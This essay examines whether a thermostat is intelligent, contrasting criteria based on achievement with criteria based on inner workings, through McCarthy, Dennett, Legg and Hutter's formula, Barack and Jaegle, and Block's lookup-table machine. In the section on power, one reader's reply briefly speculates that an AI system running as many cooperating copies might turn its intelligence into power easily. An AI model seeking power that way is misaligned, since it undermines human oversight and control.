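# Extrinsic and intrinsic intelligence, and whether a thermostat is really intelligent

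## What a thermostat does and why people disagree about it

A thermostat turns heating or cooling on and off to keep a room near a chosen temperature. It is a common example in arguments about intelligence, mostly because it is so easy to understand. People who agree on every detail of how it works still disagree about whether it has any intelligence. One explanation is that the word "intelligence" covers several properties, some concerning what a system achieves (*extrinsic*) and others concerning what goes on inside it (*intrinsic*), so the two sides may be answering different questions. Others reply that intelligence is one thing, that a thermostat either has some of it or has none, and that it makes sense to ask whether a thermostat is really intelligent.

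### How the device works

The classic household thermostat senses temperature with a bimetallic strip, which is two thin layers of different metals, such as brass and steel, bonded together. Brass expands more than steel when it warms up. UC Santa Barbara's *Bimetallic strip*, a physics demonstration page, lists the expansion per degree Celsius as 18 to 19 millionths of the metal's length for brass and 10.8 to 12.5 millionths for steel. On a ten-centimetre strip, one degree of warming lengthens the brass by a little under two thousandths of a millimetre and the steel by a little over one. Because the layers can't slide past each other, the strip bends, and its free end moves much further than either layer grows.

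Manufacturers usually wind the strip into a spiral. The dial on the front turns one end to fix the *set point*, the temperature the householder wants. The other end sits near an electrical contact. As the room cools, this free end moves until it touches the contact, which lets current flow and starts the furnace. The furnace runs until the room warms enough for the end to pull away. No part of the device stores a number. The "comparison" between the room's temperature and the set point is just the gap between the strip and the contact, and turning the dial changes how far the strip must bend to close it.

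A thermostat turns the heat on when the house is "sufficiently below" the set point, as UC Santa Barbara puts it, and off when the house gets back there. The engineering association IEEE calls this kind of margin between the on and off temperatures a dead band. Without one, the heat would switch on and off rapidly around a single temperature.

Suppose a thermostat is set to 20°C, and its contact closes at 19 and opens at 20. These numbers are invented but ordinary, since Explain that Stuff's *Thermostats* describes the device as keeping a room within 1°C of the setting. At six in the evening the room has just reached 20 and the furnace has gone off. At half past six the room has cooled to 19.5 and the furnace stays off. At seven it reaches 19, the strip touches the contact and the furnace lights. By ten past seven the room is back at 19.5, and the furnace keeps running. At twenty past it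 reaches 20, the strip pulls away and the cycle starts over. If someone opens a window, the room cools faster and the furnace runs more often, but the temperature still stays between 19 and 20 unless the night is too cold for the furnace to keep up.

The room was at 19.5 degrees twice, once with the furnace off and once with it on. What the thermostat does therefore depends on both the current temperature and whether the switch was already closed. In effect, the device has one bit of memory, and there is little else in it to support a claim that it has rich inner workings.

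Thermostats entered the argument through cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, which took shape in the 1940s. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which a system's remaining distance from its goal controls what it does next. Five years later, in *Cybernetics*, Wiener used the ordinary house thermostat as an example of a feedback loop with no human in it.

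### The disagreement

Two engineers, Nora and Viktor, might disagree about whether the thermostat just described is intelligent. Nora says it is, though only slightly, because it senses the room's temperature, turns the heat on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, and does this on both mild and bitterly cold nights. Viktor says it is a strip of metal that bends. Nora answers that a brain is a lot of cells that fire, so an unflattering description of the parts can't settle the question. Viktor grants this, but says that a person minding a stove understands something about the situation, while the thermostat doesn't understand what a room is. Nora never thought it did, and Viktor agrees that it holds the temperature better than he would by hand.

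Viktor and Nora now know the same facts about the thermostat. If Viktor took the cover off and Nora logged the temperature for a month, each could predict what the other would find. Nora still calls the thermostat intelligent, and Viktor still disagrees.

Both views appear in print. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), the computer scientist John McCarthy was willing to credit a thermostat with three beliefs. Western University's *Is Generative Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?* considers defining intelligence as the capacity to carry out functions flexibly and adaptively in interaction with an environment, and accepts that a system with a single function could then have some intelligence. A thermostat's one dial and one switch may not count as flexible, though, and the post itself acknowledges that the definition may be too deflationary to be useful. Mihai Nadin's *In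 folly ripe. In reason rotten. Putting machine theology to rest* (2017) supports Viktor's view, saying that the thermostat "unintelligently automates temperature control". The philosopher John Searle is also on Viktor's side, objecting that a machine can follow rules perfectly and understand nothing.

None of these writers disputes how a thermostat works, but they may disagree about more than the meaning of "intelligence". Nadin holds that intelligence appears only above a threshold of complexity that separates the living from the non-living, and that non-living things can at best mimic it. That is partly a claim about what non-living things can do, so it could turn out to be false.

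### Mass, weight and two kinds of criterion

The distinction in metaphysics between intrinsic and extrinsic properties shows how Nora and Viktor might both be right. A person with a mass of 80 kilograms weighs about 785 newtons on Earth and about 130 on the moon, though only the gravity has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) uses mass and weight to introduce the two terms: a thing has its intrinsic properties purely because of the way it is, and its extrinsic properties because of the way it interacts with the world. By a test the philosopher David Lewis offered, perfect duplicates always share their intrinsic properties but will differ in extrinsic ones if their surroundings differ.

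An exact copy of a thermostat, left in a drawer, regulates nothing, although its strip bends at the same temperatures. Another copy, wired by mistake to an air conditioner, starts the cooling whenever the room gets cold and keeps it on, making the room colder. Only the original holds a room near 20°C, though the three devices are identical down to the last atom. Keeping a room at 20°C is therefore like weight, because it depends on the device's surroundings, while closing a contact at 19°C is much more like mass, because all three devices do it.

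Barack and Jaegle (2022) build a theory on this sort of observation in *Extended Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that this disposition belongs to an agent together with its context, never to the agent alone. For example, a battery, a wire and a bulb socket, once connected, will light any bulb that someone screws in, but no single part or pair of parts has that disposition. By the same reasoning, Nora is wrong to praise the thermostat alone, because if anything here is intelligent, it is the thermostat, furnace and house together.

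The distinction also applies to tests of intelligence. An *extrinsic criterion* judges intelligence by what a system achieves, relative to a task, a setting or an observer. An *intrinsic criterion* judges it by what goes on inside the system, regardless of who uses or describes it. Nora uses an extrinsic criterion and Viktor an intrinsic one. Rosenblueth and colleagues drew much the same distinction in 1943. They called a study "behavioristic" if it examines an object's output and how that output relates to its input, leaving out the internal organisation, and "functional" if it examines the internal organisation. They found that behavioristic analysis treats machines and living organisms largely alike, while functional study reveals deep differences between them.

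Other writers use the labels differently. The 1943 essay calls a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful" to distinguish it from a gun, which can be fired at random as easily as at a target, but the essay is still classifying behaviour. *Cellular Automata* (2022) uses "intrinsic intelligence" for something a living being has beyond success at tasks. *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (2024) belongs to integrated information theory, an account of consciousness based on how a system's parts affect one another. In that paper, "intrinsic" concerns what something means for the system itself, and "extrinsic" concerns what it means to an observer. One extrinsic measure the paper proposes relates a computer's sensory inputs to "hidden" units deep in its network, which would count as looking inside by the definitions above.

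### Three contrasts that come apart

Some of this confusion arises because the words "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" can run together three contrasts that do not line up.

One distinction is between how well a thermostat performs and how it works inside. Besides simple on-off thermostats, IEEE lists ones with model-predictive control, which act on a forecast of the temperature. In a room whose temperature is easy to control, one of these and a metal-strip thermostat might keep it equally steady, even though they work very differently.

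Another distinction is between relational and non-relational properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a property can be both relational and intrinsic, and the many writers who treat the two terms as opposites are mistaken. Having longer legs than arms, for example, is a matter of how a person's own parts relate to each other. The thermostat also works because of a relation between its own parts, since its brass expands more than its steel. The click of the contact at 19°C is outward performance, but the disposition to click is intrinsic, because every duplicate of the thermostat has it, whatever wall it hangs on.

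People also disagree about whether it matters that the thermostat's goal comes from whoever set the dial. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls the set point a minimal mandate and classifies the thermostat as a delegated system rather than an agent, because it only compares temperatures and does not evaluate what the situation matters for. In *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent*, the cognitive scientist Luc Beaudoin, writing as luccogzest, draws a major distinction between systems that pursue goals supplied by others and systems that generate and revise their own top-level goals. A system that only works out subgoals still belongs to the first group. For example, someone planning a trip derives the goal of buying a ticket from the wish to travel, but that wish has to come from somewhere else.

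Where a system's goal comes from doesn't depend much on how complex its inner working is. An accountant filling in a client's tax return puts a lot of thought into someone else's goal, while an amoeba moving towards food pursues its own with hardly any thought. So when Viktor says that a thermostat is not intrinsically intelligent, he might mean that its inner working is too simple, that its success belongs to the whole heating system, or that its goal comes from someone else. A more sophisticated controller would address the first objection but not the last. The definitions of the two criteria concern achievement and inner working. They don't cover the origin of goals, though a particular intrinsic criterion may.

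### Three views and one argument

How to understand the quarrel depends on what sort of word "intelligence" is, and here three positions need separate names:

- *Pluralism about the word* is the view that "intelligence" stands for several distinct properties, none of which is the only correct meaning.
- *Pluralism about capacities* is the view that intelligent systems have many different abilities, which do not fit on one scale.
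- The *one-property view* is the view that intelligence is a single capacity that different systems have to different degrees.

In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) contrast realism, the view that intelligence is one property, with pluralism, the view that it is many capacities. They argue that AI researchers lean towards one or the other, mostly without saying so, and therefore interpret the same results differently. They also allow for mixed positions, since a researcher might believe in a universal capacity but still test each field separately because no universal measure is feasible yet.

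Pluralism about capacities is easy to confuse with pluralism about the word "intelligence". Oldenburg and colleagues discuss the desert ant, which finds its way home by keeping track of the distance and direction it has travelled. This method suits featureless ground but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. A pluralist about capacities concludes that there is no common scale on which to rank the ant against an animal that steers by landmarks. This is a claim about animals, so agreeing on a single definition of "intelligence" wouldn't affect it. Barack and Jaegle, for example, offer one definition and still hold that intelligence is incommensurable among agents. A pluralist about the word can accept that one of the properties called "intelligence", such as success at reaching goals in many settings, forms a single scale from thermostats to people, but denies that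 it is the only property that deserves the name.

Applied to the thermostat, pluralism about the word becomes an argument in four steps:

1. The word "intelligence" covers several distinct properties, some of them matters of what a system achieves and some of them matters of what goes on inside it.
2. These properties can come apart, and when they do, none of them is the only correct meaning of the word.
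3. The purpose of asking decides which property to ask about.
4. Once a purpose has fixed the property and the facts are in, "But is it really intelligent?" asks about nothing further, and anyone still arguing is arguing about a word.

If all four steps hold, someone choosing a heating system has reason to ask Nora's question, someone wondering whether the thermostat understands anything has reason to ask Viktor's, and the two answers do not conflict.

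Opponents can reject the argument at different steps. Someone who holds the one-property view rejects step 1, because on that view the supposedly separate properties are signs or ingredients of a single capacity, which the thermostat has only a trace of or lacks entirely. Viktor can instead admit that people use "intelligent" for achievement as well as for inner working, but reject step 2 on the grounds that calling a thermostat intelligent is a figure of speech and the inner property is the real one. Pointing to the two uses will not persuade him, because a word's uses need not have equal standing. Hunters call a wooden decoy a duck, but nobody concludes that there are two equally good answers to what a duck is.

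## Judging intelligence by what a system achieves

### McCarthy's three beliefs

Nora called the thermostat slightly intelligent because of what it does. McCarthy (1979) argued for something close to that in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*. His thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. He credited it with three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He did not credit it with any opinion about the weather, the battle of Waterloo or even whether the heat is on.

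That last omission matters for the thermostat that Nora and Viktor examined. Both times the room was at 19.5 degrees, the thermostat would have "believed" that the room was OK, but the furnace was off the first time and running the second. We can predict from this belief that the thermostat will leave the furnace as it is, but not whether the furnace is running.

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy limited which beliefs people may ascribe to a machine. The beliefs should be fairly consistent, change sensibly as information comes in, and explain the machine's behaviour as an attempt to reach its goals. If two ascriptions explained the behaviour equally well, he preferred the one with fewer beliefs, so a stone that never does anything gets none. He found it hard to ascribe beliefs to a car, though a car is far more complicated than a thermostat, so complexity doesn't decide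 whether to ascribe them.

He also found it useful to ascribe beliefs to thermostats when diagnosing a heating problem at home. When his upstairs rooms overheated, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken. A controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water but couldn't because a valve had stuck.

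In his 1983 draft, McCarthy explained that he didn't start from a definition of mind because one that included most of what human minds do would rule out every existing machine, ending the inquiry before anyone had learned much about machines. He proposed to take mental qualities "piecemeal" and ask when it is useful to ascribe each one. He compared the thermostat to the number one, which would make a stone zero. People who only dealt with thermostats wouldn't bother with beliefs, just as people who only dealt with sets of one member wouldn't bother with numbers, but a theory that has to cover larger cases works better if it includes the smallest ones.

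The comparison implies that the thermostat's beliefs are real, though very few, because one is as much a number as seven is. But the thermostat may still not be intelligent. McCarthy was writing about belief, and someone who ascribes mental qualities one at a time can't assume that a system with one of them has the rest.

His criterion depends on more than what a machine achieves. He wanted to say that a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut still knows whether the room is too cold, even though it achieves nothing, because saying so helps whoever has to repair it. He even preferred definitions that refer to a machine's internal states, since a belief may never show in behaviour. For example, a polite person can think someone is thick-headed and not say so. His criterion is still extrinsic because he chooses between ascriptions by how much they help somebody understand and predict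 the machine.

### What it takes to have a goal

McCarthy linked this idea to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. Someone taking the *physical stance* predicts from the system's parts and the laws that govern them, such as how brass expands when heated. Someone taking the *design stance* predicts from what the system is for. In Dennett's example, the owner of an alarm clock can usually tell when it will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or circuits. Someone taking the *intentional stance* treats the system as having beliefs and goals and expects it to do whatever it believes will achieve those goals.

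Manufacturers sometimes rely on the intentional stance. McCarthy quoted the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control placed on a radiator will "think" the whole room is hot and leave the bed too cold. Customers can use that warning without knowing what a bimetallic strip is.

Dennett held that if the intentional stance reliably predicts what a system does, then the system has goals in the only sense there is. A thermostat is an awkward case for this view because the physical and design stances predict its behaviour just as well, which is why McCarthy chose the example. The three stances are not interchangeable for a computer's operating system. A user whose job won't run may suspect that the system "thinks" the account is out of money. The programmer who wrote the system might be able to translate that into a statement about the computer's memory, but the user usually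 can't.

How much the intentional stance helps therefore depends on what the person using it already knows. It doesn't help Nora and Viktor, who know all about the strip. Searle would conclude that the goal belongs to the thermostat's users, not to the thermostat. But a prediction from the intentional stance can still be right or wrong, whoever makes it. If someone puts a lamp under the thermostat, the house gets cold, whether or not the people in it accept that the thermostat was misled.

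### Legg and Hutter's measure

McCarthy's one and zero were only a comparison. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed an actual number. These two AI researchers went through the definitions that psychologists and others had given, and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

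- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which lies between 0 and 1.
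- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular universal computer, called the *reference machine*.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, its "universal intelligence".

Every extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments, and they favoured simple ones, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. People asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward using Occam's razor.

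The measure is extrinsic because it does not restrict what happens inside π. The agent could be a program, a person pressing keys or a thermostat. Legg and Hutter's examples of what an environment might send to an agent include "cold" with a reward of 0, "warm" with a reward of 1 and "hot" with a reward of 0.3, which is roughly what a heated room would send to a thermostat.

An invented example with four environments shows how the sum works. One environment is a heated room, where the thermostat does very well. It earns nothing in the other three, while a general learning program does fairly well in all four.

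| Environment | K | Weight | Thermostat's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Second | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Third (heated room) | 3 | 1/8 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Fourth | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Weighted total | | | about 0.12 | 0.725 |

The thermostat heats a room better than the learner but does far worse overall. Legg and Hutter judged Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, the same way. It played superb chess but could do nothing else, so they ranked it below a crude program that keeps a table of how well each action has worked and mostly repeats the best ones.

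The two totals in the table don't determine whether the thermostat is intelligent, because the scale has no threshold where intelligence begins. A single number for every agent suits the one-property view, but the scale has no equivalent of McCarthy's zero. Some environments give a high reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that never does anything scores above zero over the full set of environments. A stone, if counted as an agent, would therefore be rated very slightly intelligent.

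Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter call this the main drawback of their definition.

### How much depends on the reference machine

A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another, so K depends on the reference machine. Switching machines changes K by no more than a constant, because a translating program of fixed length lets one machine run another's programs. For many purposes this difference hardly matters, but in Legg and Hutter's formula K is an exponent. A change of ten bits, which is trivial for a long file, multiplies or divides an environment's weight by 1,024.

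Suppose that on a different machine the heated room in the invented case has K = 1 and the other three environments have K = 5, 6 and 7. The thermostat now scores about 0.48 and the learner about 0.39, so the thermostat has overtaken the learner even though both earn the same rewards as before.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved a much stronger result for a version of the measure that gives less weight to later rewards. For any policy (a rule for acting) that a computer could carry out, and any margin, however small, there is a reference machine on which the policy scores within that margin of the best possible score. They point out that "do nothing" is such a policy. A thermostat's rule is another, since it needs only a temperature reading and one bit of memory.

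Their proof gives most of the weight to a single environment. This environment continues as usual as long as the agent follows the chosen policy. The first time the agent deviates, its reward drops to zero forever. If the chosen policy is a thermostat's, even an ideal agent will imitate a thermostat unless it expects almost no reward from doing so.

The thermostat's score could still be far below 1. The theorem shows only that it is close to the best possible score on that machine, which is low if imitating a thermostat earns little reward. Leike and Hutter also showed that the weights can give a strong agent a low score. AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter designed, gets the top score on its own reference machine but scores close to 0 on a different one, where the best agents score close to 1.

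Leike and Hutter consider these machines unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory account of what makes a machine natural. One suggestion is to allow only machines that translate easily to and from some standard machine, but somebody would have to choose the standard. This rule also might not exclude a machine rigged for thermostats, because the length of the translating program depends partly on the length of the favoured policy, and a thermostat's policy is very short.

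Another way to avoid depending on the choice of reference machine would be to rank one agent above another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent beats another in this way over all computable environments, because whatever an agent does, some environment rewards exactly that and punishes its rival.

Other critics object to the weights even on an ordinary machine. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of relating intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Both objections are compatible with the basic idea of the measure.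 But the phrase "a wide range of environments" doesn't specify how much each environment should count, and the case of the thermostat and the learner shows that this weighting can decide which of two agents scores higher.

### A threshold or a sliding scale

A yes-or-no answer about the thermostat requires a cutoff. Coelho Mollo's *Intelligent Behaviour* offers a deliberately vague one. It counts a system as intelligent if its behaviour is general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive often enough. *General* behaviour is appropriate in a variety of circumstances. *Flexible* behaviour changes suitably when circumstances are new or uncertain. *Goal-directed* behaviour is appropriate to goals that the system plausibly has. *Adaptive* behaviour changes suitably in response to what has happened to the system before.

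He leaves out the inner workings to avoid favouring humans over other animals or brains over circuits. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends a similar choice by comparing intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but both are engines because they turn another form of energy into motion. Likewise, the supplement counts anything that predicts and steers as intelligent. A metal-strip thermostat steers a room's temperature but doesn't predict anything.

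Coelho Mollo doesn't discuss thermostats, but his marks of intelligence are easy to apply to one. A thermostat's behaviour is appropriate to the goal of a steady temperature, if it can plausibly have a goal. It is flexible in a narrow way, because it copes with open windows and cold nights. But it isn't general, because he rules out systems that behave appropriately in only one kind of task. His example, recognising objects in different scenes, is far more demanding than heating a room.

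Whether a thermostat is adaptive is slightly less clear. What it does at 19.5 degrees depends on whether its switch was already closed, so its past makes some difference. But it never gets better at anything, and after ten winters it will respond to a cold evening just as it did in the first. A thermostat that learned when the household gets up would be adaptive but still have only one kind of task.

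Generality and flexibility come in degrees, and Coelho Mollo considers two ways to handle this. One is to set a threshold below which a system isn't intelligent at all, which excludes the thermostat. The other, which he calls liberal, is to say that nearly every living or artificial system is intelligent, most of them only slightly, with the thermostat near the bottom of the scale.

Coelho Mollo prefers the threshold because the liberal view makes the word "intelligence" less useful. Researchers already use "cognition" for the inner processes that guide behaviour, and they can apply it to very simple organisms if the evidence supports that. Calling a bacterium slightly intelligent then adds little to calling it cognitive. A supporter of the liberal view could further distinguish slightly intelligent systems from highly intelligent ones, but Coelho Mollo thinks the result would differ from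 his own view in little more than terminology.

This argument is weaker for thermostats than for bacteria. On the accounts of cognition he discusses, a system has to process representations whose meaning doesn't come from somebody else's purposes, or maintain and organise itself. A thermostat probably does neither, so "cognitive" can't replace "slightly intelligent". But the plainer description "regulates temperature by feedback" conveys everything that "slightly intelligent" would, and more precisely.

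Coelho Mollo claims to describe symptoms of intelligence, not its essence. He accepts that these symptoms will sometimes mislead, as with Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses sensibly by looking up every reply in a stored list. A cutoff of this kind is meant to help researchers sort the systems they actually meet, so he doesn't think one bizarre machine is a strong objection to it.

### The agent and its surroundings

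All of these proposals attribute the achievement to the agent, which Barack and Jaegle think is nearly always a mistake. They argue from what it means to have a disposition. A fragile glass would break if someone struck it. Likewise, a thermostat with the disposition to keep rooms near 20°C would warm the room whenever the temperature fell, but a thermostat in a drawer doesn't. Barack and Jaegle hold that nothing can have a disposition and also, by itself, stop that disposition from ever showing. On their view, anyone who attributes this disposition to the thermostat alone has therefore picked the wrong system.

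They argue the same about people, using the example of three men with Alzheimer's disease. Otto sets out for a museum in Manhattan carrying nothing to help him. He takes wrong turns, but the grid of streets eventually leads him there. Notto carries a notebook of directions and arrives much sooner. Wotto loses his phone on a hike in the woods and can't get back to his car. Otto can navigate because he is in Manhattan, and nothing in the story suggests that his mind is better than Wotto's.

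Barack and Jaegle take seriously the objection that the notebook may be just something Notto needs, not part of what is intelligent. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, for example, but carbon dioxide isn't part of the plant. They answer that the system includes whatever an agent needs for a particular kind of task, but not what it needs for every kind. This rule includes the street grid but excludes oxygen, which Otto needs to find a museum but also to play tennis or do arithmetic.

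This rule gives odd results for a thermostat. A thermostat has only one kind of task, so it needs nothing across several kinds, and the rule excludes nothing. The gas main would be part of the intelligent system, along with the furnace. Barack and Jaegle admit that their conditions won't settle every case.

Their view applies to AI benchmarks. Suppose the same AI model scores 70% on a reasoning test in the standard setup and 100% in a setup adapted to that model.

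On Barack and Jaegle's account, the model in each setup is a separate system with its own score, so neither figure belongs to the model alone. An admirer might say that the adapted setup let the model show what it could do, and a sceptic might say that the setup contributed to the result, but both assume that one figure is the model's own score and the other is a distortion.

They would add that even the 100% wouldn't measure general intelligence. A collection of test problems defines one specific task, doing well on that collection, and only further experiments can show whether success there goes with success at anything else. They say the same of Legg and Hutter's measure, which they regard as a legitimate test of one very large task. This fits well with Leike and Hutter's theorem, since choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing the task, and under some choices the thermostat is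 nearly unbeatable.

Barack and Jaegle also claim that artificial general intelligence, in the strict sense of an agent with a general capacity to perform tasks in any context, is impossible. Their argument does not support this conclusion. A system that did well at nearly every task in nearly every setting people care about would still depend on its surroundings in each of them, but that would give little reason to stop calling it general.

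### Power, money and a bigger furnace

In another of Barack and Jaegle's examples, Fred is a Stone Age master who makes the best axes of his time after years of training and experiment. George lives in the year 3000 and presses buttons in an automated factory, not always paying attention. George's tools are far better than Fred's and take much less effort to make. Judged by achievement, George is easily the more intelligent, though many people would pick Fred.

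In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Somebody asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that he had defined power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Defining intelligence as skill with abstract concepts avoids this problem, but Patel observes that physicists, who have this skill, don't run the world.

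The forum post *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* raises the same problem with Legg and Hutter's informal definition, arguing that a billion dollars would help a person achieve goals in a great many environments without making that person any more intelligent in the ordinary sense.

A commenter on the post replied that Legg and Hutter's formula already accounts for this, because money is part of the environment and an agent brings only its rule for acting to a new environment. By the same reasoning, Stalin would enter each environment without a party, a police force or an army. This is a good defence of the formula, but a weaker one of the one-sentence definition, which people often quote without the mathematics and which Patel had been using in conversation.

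The post's author answered that charisma and physical strength seem to belong to the person, not to the surroundings. The commenter was willing to count some charisma as intelligence, because a rule for acting can include what to say to people but can't include physical strength. The commenter admitted that the boundary blurs when the agent is part of the world it acts on, as every person and every thermostat is.

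The post's author suggests instead that intelligence helps an agent choose good plans as well as carry them out, while money and charisma mostly help with carrying them out. This boundary matches ordinary usage better than the commenter's. But someone who sees only the result may not be able to tell whether a success came from a clever plan or from ample resources. Finding out may require looking at how the agent reached its decision, which is no longer judging by achievement alone.

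Barack and Jaegle could accept the example. On their account, Stalin could do a great deal together with the Soviet state but very little alone. Patel similarly traces Trump's power to a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. He takes this as a reason to distinguish power from intelligence, while Barack and Jaegle would take it as a reason to stop crediting individuals with either.

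One reader replied to Patel that the gap between power and intelligence may be specific to humans. A person can be brilliant at physics but hopeless with people, or hold political power without knowing any physics. An AI system that understood both, and ran as thousands of cooperating copies, might turn its intelligence into power much more easily. Even if that is right, intelligence and power could go together without being the same thing.

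A thermostat's furnace is a resource, like money or power. On a very cold night, a small furnace can't keep up, and the room falls to 15 degrees. With a bigger furnace, the same thermostat keeps the room above 19. It achieves more, but nobody would say it has become more intelligent. Nora can allow for this by trying several thermostats on the same furnace in the same house and crediting each with the difference it makes. She can do this without looking inside them, but her results will hold only for similar houses and furnaces.

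## Judging intelligence by what happens inside

Nora can compare thermostats without opening them, but Viktor thinks that whether a thermostat is intelligent depends on what happens inside it. People who judge intelligence this way may be asking how a system produces its behaviour, whether its inner states mean anything to it, whether its goals are its own, or whether it experiences anything. A system can have some of these features without the others. A chess program works out a great deal but presumably feels nothing, and a newborn baby presumably feels hunger before it can work anything out.

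### The lookup-table machine

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) contains the best-known argument that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour. Block wanted to refute the view that sensible behaviour is enough for intelligence, and he began by making that view as strong as he could.

Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge types questions to a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. But judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and returning stock questions, and his secretary still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block therefore removed the judge. In his revised version, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. Because this requires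 only the capacity to reply, it includes people who are paralysed or who pretend to be stupid.

The lookup-table machine meets this definition. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagines a large team of programmers listing every one in which the second speaker replies sensibly, perhaps by asking themselves what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. The machine stores this list. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the person replies, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, picks one of those and types the fourth line.

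This machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block rates its intelligence no higher than a toaster's. If it makes a good pun, a programmer thought of the pun and put it on the list. He concludes that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation while only one is intelligent, because they produce the behaviour differently. He calls this view *psychologism*.

Psychologism doesn't require an intelligent system to work the way people do. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, contribute to our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds turn out to run on different engineering principles from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He claims only that at least one way of producing sensible behaviour doesn't count as intelligent.

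A thermostat's entire behaviour also fits in a table. The room is at 19 degrees or below, at 20 or above, or in between, and the switch is open or closed, which makes six rows. A chip that looked up the right row would run the furnace exactly as the metal strip does. A thermostat lacks the "richness" of processing that Block thinks intelligence requires. He admits he can't define this richness, but it may involve general principles of learning and problem solving.

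The thermostat fails for a slightly different reason than the lookup-table machine. Its manufacturer supplied a rule for when to light the furnace, and the thermostat applies that rule to temperatures nobody foresaw. Block accepts that if engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is, however much work the parents put in. In that sense the thermostat's performance is its own too, though very little processing produces it.

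### Whether the machine's size matters

Nobody could build the lookup-table machine as Block first describes it. A conversation of 1,000 characters is under 200 words, or a minute or two of talk. With 30 symbols to choose from (the letters, a space and three punctuation marks), there are 30^1,000 possible strings of that length, or about 10^1,477. Most of these are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^1,000 made sense, the list would have about 10^477 entries, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

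Block estimated that an hour of conversation would take 10^1,500 strings, assuming 100 sentences with 10^15 meaningful possibilities for each. He also described a smaller machine that stores one good reply to each possible remark instead of every sensible conversation. If the human types half of the 1,000 characters and may type anything, that machine still needs more than 10^738 branches.

Block answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. Defining a king as the richest man in the country would be wrong even if every king so far had fit the definition, because a king could be poor. Likewise, an unintelligent system that could converse sensibly would refute the definition of intelligence, even if no one could ever build it.

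The definition might instead be a law of human psychology, so that sensible conversation guarantees intelligence as a matter of fact. Block replied that physics rules out his machine by limiting how much information fits into a given space. If matter were infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit inside a human head, and people's minds could still work as they do now. The law would then still hold for people, but the machine would break it.

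He also tried to make the machine more practical. Most people wander off the point or complain when a test goes on too long, so a machine that only had to match them might manage with a few stored conversations and some of ELIZA's tricks. This is the least convincing part of his reply, because he admits that such tricks only delay the explosion in the number of conversations the machine must store.

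Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, held that the task of intelligence is to avoid that explosion. A defender of the behavioural definition could therefore require a machine to produce sensible replies without an exploding search. Block points out that this concedes his point, since it puts a condition on what happens inside the machine. He is right, but an outsider can partly check that condition. Anyone who knows how much memory a machine has can tell whether it could be storing every conversation. A machine the size of an ordinary computer that talks sensibly for an hour on any topic must be doing something other than looking up complete conversations.

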